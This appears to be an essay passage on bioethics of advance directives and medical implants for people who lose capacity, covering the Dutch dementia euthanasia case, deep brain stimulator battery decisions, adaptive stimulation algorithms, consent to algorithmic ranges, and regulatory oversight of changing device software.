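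The woman had watched her mother spend years in a nursing home with dementia. Soon after her diagnosis in 2012, she wrote that she wanted euthanasia while she was "still somewhat competent" and could no longer live at home with her husband. In January 2015 she changed this to "when I consider the time right" and added that it should happen at her request. Nobody knows why she made these changes. During her last year at home she told her family doctor several times that she wanted euthanasia if she had to go into a nursing home. She also often said at home that she wanted to die, "but not now".

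After the woman entered the nursing home, her husband asked the geriatrician to act on the directive. She missed him badly and was often distressed, though another doctor found her cheerful. When the geriatrician asked whether she wanted to die, she replied several times with something like "not now, it has not gotten that bad yet!"

The geriatrician consulted two independent doctors, who supported her decision to go ahead. She did not tell the patient what she planned. With the family's knowledge, she put a sedative in the patient's coffee to keep her from resisting. The patient drew back when the geriatrician inserted the drip. As the lethal drug was going in, the patient woke and tried to sit up. Her family held her down, and the geriatrician gave her the rest of the drug.

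### How the courts read her directive

The committee that reviews euthanasia cases found that the geriatrician should have stopped when her patient drew back. It also found the two versions of the directive too contradictory to replace a request. A disciplinary board reprimanded the geriatrician, and an appeal board reduced the reprimand to a warning. Prosecutors then charged her in the first criminal case since the euthanasia law took effect in 2002, though they asked the court not to punish her. The district court found that she had acted lawfully. It reasoned that requiring the patient to choose the moment herself would have made her directive useless once she lost capacity, because the directive would only have announced a later request.

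In April 2020, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) upheld that decision and threw out the warning. Doctors may interpret a directive using all the evidence of what the patient intended, not just its wording. The directive must specifically ask for euthanasia in a state of advanced dementia, and the patient must be suffering unbearably. A doctor can't go ahead if the patient's behaviour or words show that her condition is not the one she had in mind when she wrote the directive. But once she is unable to form a will on the matter, a contrary statement does not automatically withdraw her request. If she may behave irrationally or unpredictably, the doctor may have reason to sedate her beforehand.

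The ruling draws on both sides of the philosophical dispute. It gives precedent autonomy great weight but also requires that the patient be suffering in the present. A woman as happy as Margo could not receive euthanasia under it, whatever she had written beforehand.

The Dutch Bishops' Conference, in its *Reaction* to the judgment (2020), asked whether a declaration signed four years earlier still expressed the patient's actual will. That is a fair question about any old directive, but it has less force here because she had revised hers about fifteen months before she died. Buijsen's main criticism is that the court relied on parliamentary papers from twenty years earlier and never mentioned the right to life or the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. He also points out that the law, read literally, lets a directive take effect only when the patient can no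 longer express her will, which would mean a deep coma. The court could answer this point because the legislators had explicitly had dementia in mind. It had no comparable answer on human rights, and Buijsen is right that such a hard case called for one.

The court was also right that doctors have to interpret directives, since few people foresee the exact situation they end up in. Its reasoning was weakest on the patient's "not now". The geriatrician had said that she would have gone ahead even if the patient had said she did not want to die, because dementia had made such statements meaningless. But the woman had written that she wanted euthanasia when she considered the time right, so "not now" was consistent with her directive, and it matched what she had said at home. The remark may have been confused, but it was at least as good a guide to her wishes as the words she had added in 2015.

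Her movements during the procedure are harder to interpret. The disciplinary board thought nobody could establish their meaning afterwards, and a half-sedated person may well pull away from a needle without objecting to anything else. But the movements were unclear partly because of the sedative, which may have spared her fear and also took away most of her chance to object.

The case is unusual even in the Netherlands. Doctors there reported euthanasia for 947 people with dementia between 2012 and 2019, and only 14 of those cases were based on a written directive. The case also differs from most decisions about implants, because a directive asking a doctor to end a life needs stronger support than one refusing an operation.

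### Will and preferences in place of best interests

Buijsen mentions another treaty that the court did not discuss, the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Article 12 gives people with disabilities legal capacity on an equal basis with others. It obliges states to provide the support people need to exercise that capacity, and to respect their "rights, will and preferences". In its 2014 interpretation of the article, General Comment 1, the UN committee that monitors the convention rejects taking decisions away from people because they fail a test of mental capacity. The committee says that if nobody can discover what a person wants even after significant efforts, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not on her best interests.

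This would overturn much of the law in the earlier cases, including the English capacity test. The committee supports advance directives but wants the person herself to specify when one takes effect, without anyone first finding that she lacks capacity.

Its approach is attractive in the Dutch case because it would have required the geriatrician to try to tell the woman what was about to happen and look for her response. The disciplinary board criticised the geriatrician for not trying, and noted that doctors have to do so even before compulsory treatment.

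The main objection is that a person's will and preferences can conflict, and the committee gives no rule for choosing between them. Margo's directive seems to express her will, but her pleasure in each day suggests that she prefers to stay alive. If "will" means a person's settled values, the committee's standard leads back to Dworkin's position. If it means whatever Margo wants now, her directive hardly matters.

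Critics also worry about people who refuse help in a crisis. A delirious man who pulls out his drip is expressing a preference. If his doctors may not take his incapacity into account, they have little ground for putting the drip back. There is also a concern about who interprets a person's wishes. A daughter who decides what her mother's gestures mean has much the same power as a surrogate, but may face fewer checks on how she uses it if everyone calls her a supporter.

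General comments do not bind states, and the Netherlands declared when it ratified the convention that the treaty allows others to decide for a person as a last resort. The committee's view is still a useful check on surrogates, since "best interests" can easily become whatever a reasonable stranger would choose, but that view works less well as a complete replacement for capacity.

### When the battery runs down in a hospice

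Suppose Helen, who is 76, has had deep brain stimulation (DBS) for Parkinson's disease for eleven years. She now also has dementia and lives in a hospice, and her stimulator's battery has about three months left. Years ago she wrote that she wanted no more operations once she could no longer recognise her children. She no longer recognises them, but she feeds herself, hums along to the radio and likes to sit in the garden.

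Helen is fictional, but her situation will become common. Lonergan and colleagues report that up to 80% of people with Parkinson's have dementia after twenty years. Batteries that can't be recharged need surgical replacement every four or five years, so many patients will need a new one when they can no longer decide whether to have the surgery.

A defibrillator keeps shocking a dying patient until someone switches it off, but Helen's stimulator will stop unless someone acts. Switching off a defibrillator tends to make the patient more comfortable, whereas letting the stimulator run down could make the rest of Helen's life much less pleasant, because it may be relieving stiffness and tremor. It is also not a reliable way to shorten her life.

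The best evidence on stopping comes from *Risk‐Benefit Considerations in Deep Brain Stimulation Discontinuation for Late‐Stage Parkinson's Disease* (Antenucci, Gozzi and colleagues, 2026), which studied 25 people at a hospital in Ferrara, Italy, whose stimulation ended when the battery needed replacing. A year later, 15 were still managing on medicine alone. The other ten needed another device within three months. Six got a new stimulator battery, after about 18 days on average, and four got a pump that delivers medicine into the gut.

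The patients who managed without stimulation had used it for longer than the others, 12.3 years compared with 8.6. Earlier research found that long use made stopping more dangerous, and a sample of 25 patients is too small to resolve the disagreement. Average scores on a short cognitive test were around 15 out of 30, which suggests that many of these patients could not have weighed the decision themselves. Doctors, families and patients made the decision in varying combinations, and the study does not distinguish between them.

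Stopping stimulation is occasionally fatal. The German neurology guideline *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes* describes long-term patients who become extremely rigid and feverish within hours or days of losing stimulation. Adjusting their medicine is not enough, and they recover only when stimulation resumes. Deaths listed in *Parkinsonism-Hyperpyrexia Syndrome*, a review of published cases, include patients whose doctors replaced the device late or not at all.

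Ömercikoğlu Özden, Durmaz Çelik and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson's Disease Patients*, call severe withdrawal syndrome rare because only three of their 210 patients (1.4%) needed intensive care for it. But 182 of those patients never had a battery fail. Among the other 28, the rate was about one in nine. The true rate could easily be half or double that, but a family deciding whether to let a battery run down should be told one in nine rather than 1.4%.

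The operation seems fairly safe. *Deep Brain Stimulation Generator Replacement in End-Stage Parkinson Disease* (2019) reports no infections or readmissions among 11 patients in the last stage of the disease. A complication rate of one in five could have gone unnoticed in so few patients, but among patients at all stages of the disease, only 0.6% of 172 replacements were followed by an early infection.

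Helen's doctors also should not assume that the stimulator still helps her. *When battery exhaustion lets the lame walk* describes a retired teacher who had needed a wheelchair outside his home for years because of side effects from his stimulation. Doctors discovered the cause by chance when the battery ran out, and his walking and speech partly recovered after they reprogrammed the device. The sensible course is a supervised trial with Helen's stimulation off while the battery still works, so that staff can restart it at once if she gets worse.

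If Helen gets worse, her family has to decide whether her directive rules out a new battery. Dworkin would give her earlier refusal priority, but only after establishing what she meant by it. If she was trying to avoid a burdensome end, leaving her rigid in bed would defeat her purpose. Dresser would look at her comfort now, and Jaworska would ask whether she still values feeding herself and sitting outside. All three could support replacing the battery. They would disagree with one another if Helen had written that she understood what would happen and still wanted no operation.

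An English doctor could not ignore Helen's refusal just because it now looked unwise, since a valid advance decision to refuse treatment is binding. But under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, the decision does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that she did not anticipate circumstances that would have changed her mind. If nobody had told Helen that losing stimulation might be dangerous, her doctors would have a good argument that this exception applied. If she had only days to live, an operation would be pointless in any case, and her team should focus on medicine she would not have to swallow.

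### What a directive about a stimulator should settle

Few advance directives give much help with decisions about an implanted device. Klietz, Öcalan and colleagues (2019) examined 76 of them in *Advance Directives of German People with Parkinson's Disease Are Unspecific*. Over 90% clearly stated a wish about artificial feeding, but hardly any mentioned treatments specific to Parkinson's. The researchers did not count how many of the writers had stimulators, so some had no reason to mention one. Only four of the 82 people in the study had taken advice from a neurologist. German courts require directives to be specific, and a general refusal of life-prolonging treatment gives little guidance on a device that mainly affects movement.

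A later German paper, *Consensus-Based Recommendations for Advance Directives of People with Parkinson's Disease* (Klietz, Berndt and colleagues, 2020), offers better wording. Neurologists and palliative care specialists approved two clauses on DBS, in which patients choose whether they want a new battery, or further recharging, if the stimulation no longer works well. Both cover the easier situation, in which patients would lose little by stopping. Neither would help Helen, whose stimulation still works but whose mind has changed. The same experts approved a clause in which patients choose whether a drug pump should continue after they lose capacity, and stimulators need one too.

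A directive for someone like Helen should answer at least these questions.

| Decision | What the user should record |
|---|---|
| The battery runs down while stimulation still helps | Whether to accept an operation after losing capacity, and whether recharging alone is acceptable |
| Stimulation seems to have stopped helping | Whether doctors may test this by switching it off, and when they must switch it back on |
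| The user has dementia but seems content | Whether that should change any refusal written earlier |
| The user resists an operation, recharging or a new setting | Whether staff should stop, and who decides what happens next |
| Movement and clear thinking need different settings | Which matters more, and how much distress is acceptable for the sake of either |

The user should also give reasons, because an instruction such as "no more operations" is hard to interpret on its own. If the user adds "because the last one left me confused for a month", a surgeon can infer that a short procedure under local anaesthetic might be acceptable. Klietz, Berndt and colleagues also recommend naming someone who can judge changes in the patient's mood and behaviour. This person need not be the surrogate, since a nurse who sees Helen every day may notice more than a son who lives abroad.

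Sankary, a clinical ethicist, told the medical writer Kusterbeck that patients should have a chance to think about battery replacement and surrogates before the first operation. Lonergan and colleagues advise offering to review plans at least once a year. Annual reviews would have given someone a chance to tell Helen about withdrawal, and would have shown her doctors whether her view changed as her illness progressed.

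Other stimulators need different instructions. A vagus nerve stimulator for epilepsy can cause coughing and difficulty swallowing, which are more dangerous in a frail patient. CURE Epilepsy, summarising a proposed guideline, advises checking regularly for these effects and changing the settings if they appear. Staff can switch the device off quickly by taping a magnet to the chest. They must have the device removed before cremation because it can explode.

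### Whether distress should count as a refusal

Helen can't revoke a directive in writing, but she can push away the nurse who prepares her for surgery. If she does, the nurse should stop and find out why. Helen may be cold, in pain or afraid of a stranger, and the nurse may be able to fix that. If Helen resists every time, her team should need a much better reason to operate than a sentence she wrote eight years ago.

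An implant that sensed movement and heart rate might detect the same distress, but not what the distress was about. If it switched off whenever Helen became agitated, she might become stiff and more agitated, and in rare cases this could set off the withdrawal syndrome. Continuing stimulation despite her agitation, because she had once consented to it, would mean treating her reactions as meaningless, much as the geriatrician treated her patient's words.

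A better response would be to alert the staff, keep the current setting and postpone any increase until someone had seen Helen. The staff could then change one thing at a time. If she became upset whenever stimulation rose and settled when it fell, that would be good evidence that she disliked its effects, even if she could not explain why. She should not need to pass a capacity test before anyone acts on this evidence, particularly when turning the device down is safe and easy to reverse.

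The absence of distress is much weaker evidence of agreement, because Parkinson's can leave a person's face almost expressionless and dementia can make people apathetic. A more capable implant that calmed its user to avoid resistance would have the same effect as the sedative in the coffee, without anyone having to administer it. Designers should therefore prevent implants from doing this and leave any decision to sedate a patient to the people caring for her.

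## Adaptive brain stimulation that patients cannot adjust

Helen's stimulator delivers the same pulses whether she is asleep or sitting in the garden. An adaptive stimulator would vary them through the day, within limits her neurologist had chosen. In *Developing adaptive deep brain stimulation to treat Parkinson's* (Hannon, 2026), the Stanford neurologist Bronte-Stewart, who led the method's development with the manufacturer Medtronic, compares constant stimulation to taking two blood pressure drugs and never measuring your blood pressure. The comparison is good, except that people who measure their blood pressure can read the number and act on it, while people with an adaptive stimulator mostly can't.

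### From brain signal to current

In Parkinson's disease, nerve cells around the electrode tend to fire together in a rhythm of about 13 to 30 cycles a second, the beta band. The rhythm is usually strong when a patient is slow and stiff, and it weakens when medicine or stimulation takes effect. Adaptive stimulators use the strength of this rhythm as an indirect measure of the symptoms.

*Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) explains how the loop works in Medtronic's Percept device. The electrode that delivers the pulses also records the electrical activity around it, 250 times a second. Software calculates the strength of the rhythm in a narrow frequency band that a clinician has picked for that patient, and compares it with one or two thresholds. If the reading stays beyond a threshold long enough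 to rule out a brief fluctuation, the current starts to change. The new current alters the rhythm, the electrode records the change, and the cycle repeats.

With a single threshold, the current climbs to its upper limit when the rhythm is above the threshold and drops towards its lower limit when the rhythm is below it, taking about a quarter of a second either way. With two thresholds, the current rises slowly when the rhythm is above the upper threshold, falls slowly when it is below the lower one, and holds steady in between. By default, a rise takes two and a half minutes and a fall takes five.

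The clinician sets the upper limit at the strongest current that controls symptoms without troublesome side effects while the patient is off medication. The lower limit is the weakest current that still controls symptoms while the patient is on medication. In some earlier studies, the current could fall to zero, and symptoms occasionally came back. The control loop does not learn, and its thresholds and limits stay the same until a clinician changes them.

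*Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) reports that beta explains only about 17% to 20% of the variation in symptom severity between patients and is a poor guide to tremor. The device relies on changes within one patient, which may follow symptoms more closely. But movement can create electrical noise that the software counts as beta. Too much treatment can cause involuntary movements, called dyskinesia, and the noise from these movements may raise the current and make them worse.

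### A worked example with a lost signal

Suppose Tom did well for years on a constant 2.0 milliamps (mA). His neurologist switches him to adaptive stimulation with two thresholds and lets the current range from 1.6 to 2.4 mA. The current rises when the beta reading is above 700 and falls when it is below 400. It takes two and a half minutes to rise from the minimum to the maximum and five minutes to fall back. The example is invented, but its currents are close to the averages that Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) report for real patients in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*.

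| Time | Tom's condition | Beta reading | Current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Moving well | 550 | Stays at 2.0 mA |
| 11:00 | Stiff, because his last tablet is wearing off | 820 | Rises to 2.4 mA in 75 seconds |
| 11:45 | Moving well after his next tablet | 300, then 500 | Falls to 2.0 mA, then holds as the reading recovers |
| 15:00 | Stiff again, but the signal has dropped out | 50 | Falls to 1.6 mA in two and a half minutes |
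| 15:30 | Still stiff, with the signal partly back | 600 | Stays at 1.6 mA |

Under this rule, a lost signal has the same effect as a low one, so at three o'clock Tom gets the minimum current, which is meant for when his tablet is working. The signal partly recovers at half past three, but a reading of 600 lies between the thresholds, where the current holds steady, so he stays at the minimum until the reading passes 700. On his old constant setting, losing the signal would not have changed the current.

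Real devices get stuck too, usually because the thresholds are wrong. Busch and colleagues switched eight patients to adaptive stimulation, controlling each side of the brain separately where possible. At the first follow-up visit, the current was stuck at its upper or lower limit on 6 of the 16 sides. Patients had between 4 and 13 programming visits before they either reached satisfactory settings or gave up. Six of the eight chose to stay on adaptive stimulation, and average ratings of well-being improved, though the patients knew which kind of stimulation they were getting.

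### What the US approval was based on

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease on 20 February 2025, as an optional feature of Medtronic's system. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) states that the feature was already present but disabled in Percept devices that surgeons had implanted since 2020. Clinicians could therefore switch it on in existing patients without an operation. Medtronic had marketed the feature in Japan since May 2020, so the Amsterdam patient mentioned earlier was probably the first in Europe to receive it, not the first in the world.

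Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA Approves Medtronic’s BrainSense Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson Disease* (2025) repeated the company's description of better symptom control "without the need for manual adjustments". Not needing manual adjustments benefits patients only as long as the automatic adjustments are right.

The main evidence came from ADAPT-PD, a trial Medtronic ran at ten centres in the United States, Canada and Europe. Bronte-Stewart and her colleagues published the results in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025). They enrolled 68 people who were already stable on continuous stimulation. After a month on their usual settings and up to two months of adjustment, those who tolerated both adaptive modes spent 30 days in each, in random order. Participants knew the stimulation was adaptive but not which mode they were in.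 They recorded in diaries every half hour how well they could move.

The goal was for at least half the participants to keep roughly as much "good time" as before, meaning hours when they moved well without troublesome dyskinesia. This happened for 91% of the 40 people assessed with two thresholds and 79% of the 35 assessed with one.

Participants counted as successes if they lost less than two hours of good time a day, so 91% is the share who did not get much worse. The researchers chose that cut-off after the fact. The FDA notes that it was stricter than the original, but that changing it ruled out formal statistical confirmation of the result.

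Results varied between patients. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that 22 people had more good time with two thresholds than with continuous stimulation, while 13 had less. With one threshold, 13 had more and 16 had less. About a third of the original 68 were not in the analysis because their signal was too poor or they could not tolerate the adaptive modes. Of the 45 who entered the long follow-up, 44 stayed on adaptive stimulation, but anyone who preferred continuous stimulation had already left the trial. Side effects were generally mild. Medtronic counted 17 related to stimulation during the main comparison, and none were serious.

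Participants were almost as likely to choose an adaptive mode that gave them less good time as one that gave them more. They may have valued something the diaries missed, such as steadier movement or fewer side effects at a bad moment. The researchers knew about these preferences only because they asked, so a machine that judges how a patient is doing could miss them.

Everyone in ADAPT-PD had to be able to give their own consent. The trial also excluded people if they or their caregiver could not work the patient controller, and the researchers told participants to pause adaptive stimulation whenever it seemed not to be working. Because these participants could report problems, the results are weaker evidence about patients who cannot.

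### Benjamin Stecher goes back to continuous stimulation

Benjamin Stecher, who has Parkinson's disease, was a prominent supporter of adaptive stimulation. His September 2026 blog post *The Problem with Adaptive DBS* (Tomorrow Edition, 2026) explains why he was giving it up. For several weeks his device had often failed to pick up a strong enough beta signal and had dropped the current to its minimum. That level suited him when he was asleep, but during the day it left him slower than he had been for some time, with slurred speech, a shuffling walk and more freezing episodes. He also had a few falls.

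Stecher could make small adjustments himself on continuous stimulation, but in adaptive mode even a minor change required a clinic appointment. He could still leave adaptive mode and found switching back easy, though he felt guilty about it because his clinical team had spent hours tuning the algorithm. He does not name his device's manufacturer. On Medtronic's system, the patient's controller has a pause function that returns the current to a fixed level the clinician chose beforehand.

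This is one man's account, written as he was switching back, too soon to know whether the falls would stop. Parkinson's symptoms also vary from week to week regardless of the device. But his explanation is credible because the same mechanism kept Tom stuck at 1.6 mA, and Busch and colleagues saw similar problems in the clinic.

Stecher's settings may be partly at fault. His minimum stimulation level was right for the night, whereas clinicians in ADAPT-PD aimed for a minimum that still controlled symptoms. Busch and colleagues found that testing the minimum while medicine was working had set it too low for four of their eight patients. In such cases, they recommend testing it after the medicine has worn off. A higher minimum might have spared Stecher some of those falls, but it wouldn't answer his complaint, because only the clinic could raise the minimum.

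In a note added to the post, Alfonso Fasano, a neurologist who worked on ADAPT-PD, replied that adaptive stimulation can do more than detect beta frequencies, and that "we're learning new tricks daily" now that it is on the market. The first claim is true, at least in research. Koeglsperger and colleagues, who include Fasano, describe a blinded trial in which a faster rhythm, gamma, tracked the effects of medicine better than beta did. *Neurotech has a timing problem* (BCI, Decoded, 2026) reviews a study that timed stimulation to the swing of each leg. Participants reported fewer falls at home, but only three people completed that comparison, and tuning took an average of 6.4 visits of about five hours each.

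Better signals would help future patients but would not have helped Stecher that month. The review that Fasano co-wrote is closer to Stecher's position than the note suggests. It recommends continuous stimulation, which Stecher went back to, as the default when there is no reliable signal.

### If he had not been able to complain

Stecher knew how the algorithm worked, connected his falls with the current, and could leave the adaptive mode. If he had also had dementia, a relative would still have seen the falls and heard the slurring, but people expect both when Parkinson's gets worse, so a doctor might have increased his medicine. The Percept device stores averages of the signal and the current for up to 60 days. A clinician who downloaded the record could see that the current was at its minimum, but someone would first have to suspect the stimulator.

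The FDA's summary lists being unable to operate the patient's controller as a reason not to implant the system, unless the patient has the necessary help. This rule is sensible, but doctors apply it when they choose a treatment, and the patient may develop dementia ten years later. By then the helper may have died or moved away.

A safer design would return the current to the patient's old fixed setting whenever the signal had been missing for a while. But beta also falls during sleep and when medicine is working, so the software would sometimes mistake a healthy low reading for a lost signal. For most patients this mistake would do little harm. They had lived with the fixed setting day and night before switching to adaptive stimulation, and at worst they would get a little more current than they needed. Someone whose disease or medicine had changed since then would need a newer fallback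 setting.

Pausing the adaptive mode is also a good power to give a surrogate or care worker, because it leaves the stimulator on and anyone can reverse it an hour later. Reprogramming the thresholds needs a specialist, but a daughter could reasonably pause the adaptive mode after her father's second fall and ring the clinic in the morning. She would need the controller and training in how to use it.

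### How much control to hand over

Researchers anticipated some of these problems. For *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020) interviewed 23 people, including neurologists, surgeons, engineers and trial coordinators. All but one worked on trials of adaptive stimulation, which covered movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease and psychiatric disorders such as depression. Of those interviewed, 57% raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control over stimulation.

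That is 13 people, whom the interviewers found partly by asking participants to suggest others. The interviewers also asked directly about automatic adjustment, so some of the 13 might not have raised it themselves. More of the group worried about data privacy (91%) and safety (83%). No patients took part. The percentage is therefore a poor measure of how serious the problem is, and the reasons for the concern are more useful.

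The researchers disagreed about who should control the stimulation. One thought the ability to switch back to conventional stimulation largely solved the problem. Others wanted to restrict what patients could do, especially in obsessive-compulsive disorder, where electrodes may stimulate the brain's reward system and a patient could overuse them. Some also wanted to require clinicians to get the patient's permission each time they changed the stimulation. Muñoz and colleagues also cite a 2016 study in which most people with conventional stimulators preferred clinicians to have most of the control, so Stecher may be unusual in how much he wants for himself.

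He asks only, however, that patients have some ability to adjust the range. For someone with Parkinson's, a clinician could allow small changes to the minimum, within bounds already tested for side effects. The danger of overuse is lower than with stimulation of a reward circuit, but stimulation for Parkinson's sometimes causes mania. A patient who lost capacity could lose this control but keep the pause, which returns the device to a previously acceptable setting.

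### Agreeing to a range instead of a setting

One of the researchers wondered whether anyone can fully consent to adaptive stimulation, because it is "almost as though the intervention is changing at each time point". Taken literally, this would mean that patients cannot fully consent to a lot of ordinary medicine either. A patient who agrees to a general anaesthetic does not approve each dose. She agrees to its purpose, and an anaesthetist watches continuously to see that each dose serves it. With adaptive stimulation, the only continuous check is a measurement of the strength of one brain rhythm.

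As far as anyone knows, Stecher's current never left the range he had agreed to, but it was low at the wrong time of day. Patients accept a low minimum on the understanding that they will get it when they need little stimulation. If the signal fails, that condition is no longer met, even though they approved every setting. It would be too strong to say that Stecher was then being treated without his consent, because he knew what was happening and could leave. The case for saying so would be much stronger for a patient who could not understand what was happening or leave.

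Consent should therefore cover the rule for adjusting the current as well as the current's limits. Tom's neurologist could explain that the device responds to a signal that sometimes disappears, and ask what he would want when that happens. Tom might reply that if he spends more than two hours a day at the minimum current and seems stiff, his wife should put him back on 2.0 mA. The discussion would take five minutes, and his answer would still help her decide what to do if he later developed dementia.

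Consent to a range is harder to give when the device treats mood. Tom can try 1.6 mA in the clinic and feel what it does to his walking, but a woman with depression can't easily find out in an afternoon how she would feel after a month at either limit. Since stimulation can change what people want, her being content afterwards would not show that she had agreed to the setting. One researcher worried that a device might also misclassify happiness at a family wedding as hypomania, or grief as depression.

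Another researcher suggested that the device could alert patients before changing the current and let them override the change. Doing this for every change would be impractical, as Richter noted of a similar idea, but alerts make sense for unusual events, such as the current staying at one of its limits for several hours. The alerts could go to a second person when the patient cannot act on them.

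### Whether the implant itself can violate someone's rights

In *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) consider a device that goes beyond its user's consent and ask who has wronged her. Their imagined patient, X, has a brain implant for depression. She knows that its algorithm will adapt, and her doctors have told her that it will act on the serotonin system, as her antidepressants did. Months later, the algorithm starts stimulating the brain's dopamine-based reward circuits instead. This prevents a depressive episode but makes her euphoric and impulsive and reduces her self-control.

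They compare this to a surgeon who has permission to remove an ovarian cyst, notices suspicious spots and performs a second, non-urgent procedure. The patient's consent to the first operation does not cover the second. Likewise, X's consent to an adaptive device is not "carte blanche" for whatever the algorithm does.

The surgeon plainly wrongs his patient, but it isn't obvious who wrongs X. Tesink and colleagues doubt that it is the designer, whose control shrinks as the algorithm learns, or the doctor, who may not know what the device is doing until afterwards. They suggest that it may be the implant. Rights against interference with the mind normally apply only against moral agents, so the implant would have to be one. On some philosophical accounts it could be, because they require only that a system act without direct control, interact with its surroundings, adapt, and do things that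 matter morally. The system doesn't have to be conscious or able to deserve blame.

Tesink and colleagues then point out that the answer depends on whether X and her implant are separate agents. If they are, the implant can infringe her rights as another person could. But if it has become so involved in producing her thoughts and actions that the two form a single agent, there is no other agent to infringe her rights. Her euphoria would then be like an unwanted memory that comes to mind. In a third, hybrid case, the two sometimes act together and sometimes apart, and whether her rights are at stake depends on which they were doing at the time.

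Many philosophers would reject the first step, because they think a moral agent must be conscious or able to reason about right and wrong. Tesink and colleagues acknowledge this and assume the weaker definition for the sake of argument. Today's commercial stimulators probably do not meet even that definition, because they follow a fixed rule and do not adapt it.

The implant also probably does not have to be an agent for somebody to have wronged X. A person who sets a trap and goes home has wronged whoever steps in it, even though he has no control over the trap when it closes. The comparison is imperfect because X's doctors and the manufacturer meant her no harm, but they put a learning system in her brain that could stimulate her reward circuits, and they could have made those circuits off limits. In response to a similar suggestion, Tesink and colleagues argue that waiting for a doctor's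 approval would be too slow in an emergency such as a seizure. But a fixed limit on where the device may stimulate requires no waiting, and the change in this case developed over several months, which left plenty of time to ask X.

The single-agent view also implies that X would lose her rights against the implant as it became more involved in her mental life, which is when she would seem to need them most. The argument that a pacemaker becomes part of the patient had the same problem. Helping to cause someone's thoughts is also not enough to make a thing part of her. Antidepressants do that, and nobody thinks they become part of the person who takes them. X cannot inspect what the algorithm is doing and has never endorsed it, which are good reasons to treat it as separate from her.

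Tesink and colleagues think the question matters in practice because a doctor who knowingly leaves the device running can be complicit only if some other agent is doing wrong. They accept that the doctor could be responsible for negligence regardless. The most useful part of the paper is its point about consent, which does not depend on whether the implant is an agent. X's doctor should stop the stimulation as soon as anyone notices what it is doing, because X did not agree to it.

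### What the law requires of changing software

The Percept device already contained the adaptive feature, but Medtronic still needed a new approval, backed by a clinical trial, before US clinicians could turn it on. A company that had to do this for every revision would rarely improve its software. Since December 2022, section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let manufacturers submit a plan for future changes. For AI software, FDA guidance first finalised in December 2024 recommends that the plan describe each change, explain how it will be developed and tested, and assess its benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan still needs one.

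This resembles a patient's consent to a range, since the regulator approves limits on future changes rather than each version. But the plan is between the company and the FDA, and although the agency can require new labelling as the device changes, its approval of a plan does not mean that any patient has agreed to an update. A clinic would still have to ask the patient, or the surrogate if the patient had lost capacity. A security fix hardly needs a long conversation, but a change that lets the device respond to a different brain signal does, because it alters the rule the patient agreed to.

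In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, override its output, and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". Article 14 does not yet bind the makers of implants. The act as passed in 2024 applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest.

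The act may never apply to a stimulator like Tom's. It defines AI by its ability to infer how to produce an output, and its recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people, which fairly describes comparing a reading with two thresholds. Patient X's learning implant would almost certainly count as AI, and as high-risk because EU device law requires an outside assessment of such implants.

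Suddenly losing stimulation can be dangerous for someone who has relied on it for years, so the safe state for a brain stimulator is often not "off". Returning to a tested fixed setting is usually a better way to stop an adaptive mode. Article 14 also does not require the overseer to be the patient or anyone who lives with them. The act expects the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to someone with the right training and authority, probably a member of the clinic's staff in the case of an implant. A spouse or care worker is more likely to see the falls first, and Article 14 does not guarantee that they will have the controller.

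## Implants that respond to seizures and overdoses

When an adaptive stimulator fails to control a Parkinson's patient's symptoms, someone usually has hours or days to notice that the patient is falling. A seizure or an opioid overdose leaves far less time, and the person having it often can't ask for help. An implant can warn the user beforehand, while they can still decide what to do, or it can treat the emergency automatically.

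### A warning light for seizures

Cook, O'Brien and colleagues (2013) tested an implant that warns of seizures in *Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system*. In this Australian trial, surgeons implanted the system in 15 adults with epilepsy that drugs had failed to control. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, and a unit under the collarbone sent the recordings to a handheld device. The software learned each person's patterns and showed a red light when a seizure was likely. Some users also had a blue light that showed when a seizure was unlikely. The implant gave no treatment, so a user who saw the red light had to decide whether to take medicine, sit somewhere safe or ring a friend.

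Eleven people went on to receive warnings, and the system met the researchers' targets in eight of them. In two people, every seizure came while the light was red, with an average warning of 114 minutes. The blue light was correct at least 98% of the time in the five people who had it, but someone who takes a bath alone whenever the light is blue could still have a seizure in the water.

Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) interviewed six of the 15 for *Embodiment and Estrangement*. Four felt more confident or more in control. One of them said she could now bathe and bake safely, and that the device "became me". A fifth ignored the warnings and carried on as before. The sixth became depressed. She had coped with epilepsy by pretending it didn't exist, which was impossible with a device that was "always beeping and always red".

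Six interviews can't show how common each reaction is. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that, until researchers know more, trials might turn away people whose illness already troubles their self-image. That might have spared the sixth woman, but it would also exclude people who would have done well. It seems better to let users control the warnings. The sixth woman might have coped if the device had alerted a relative instead of her.

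A warning leaves the decision with the user, who can act on it or ignore it. *The Effects of Closed-Loop Brain Implants on Autonomy and Deliberation* (2018), which also draws on this trial, describes the patient as staying in the "decisional loop" and notes that this carries its own risks. The user also has to be able to understand the warning light. For someone with advanced dementia, the warning would have to go to a carer, who would then make the decision.

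### When the company closed

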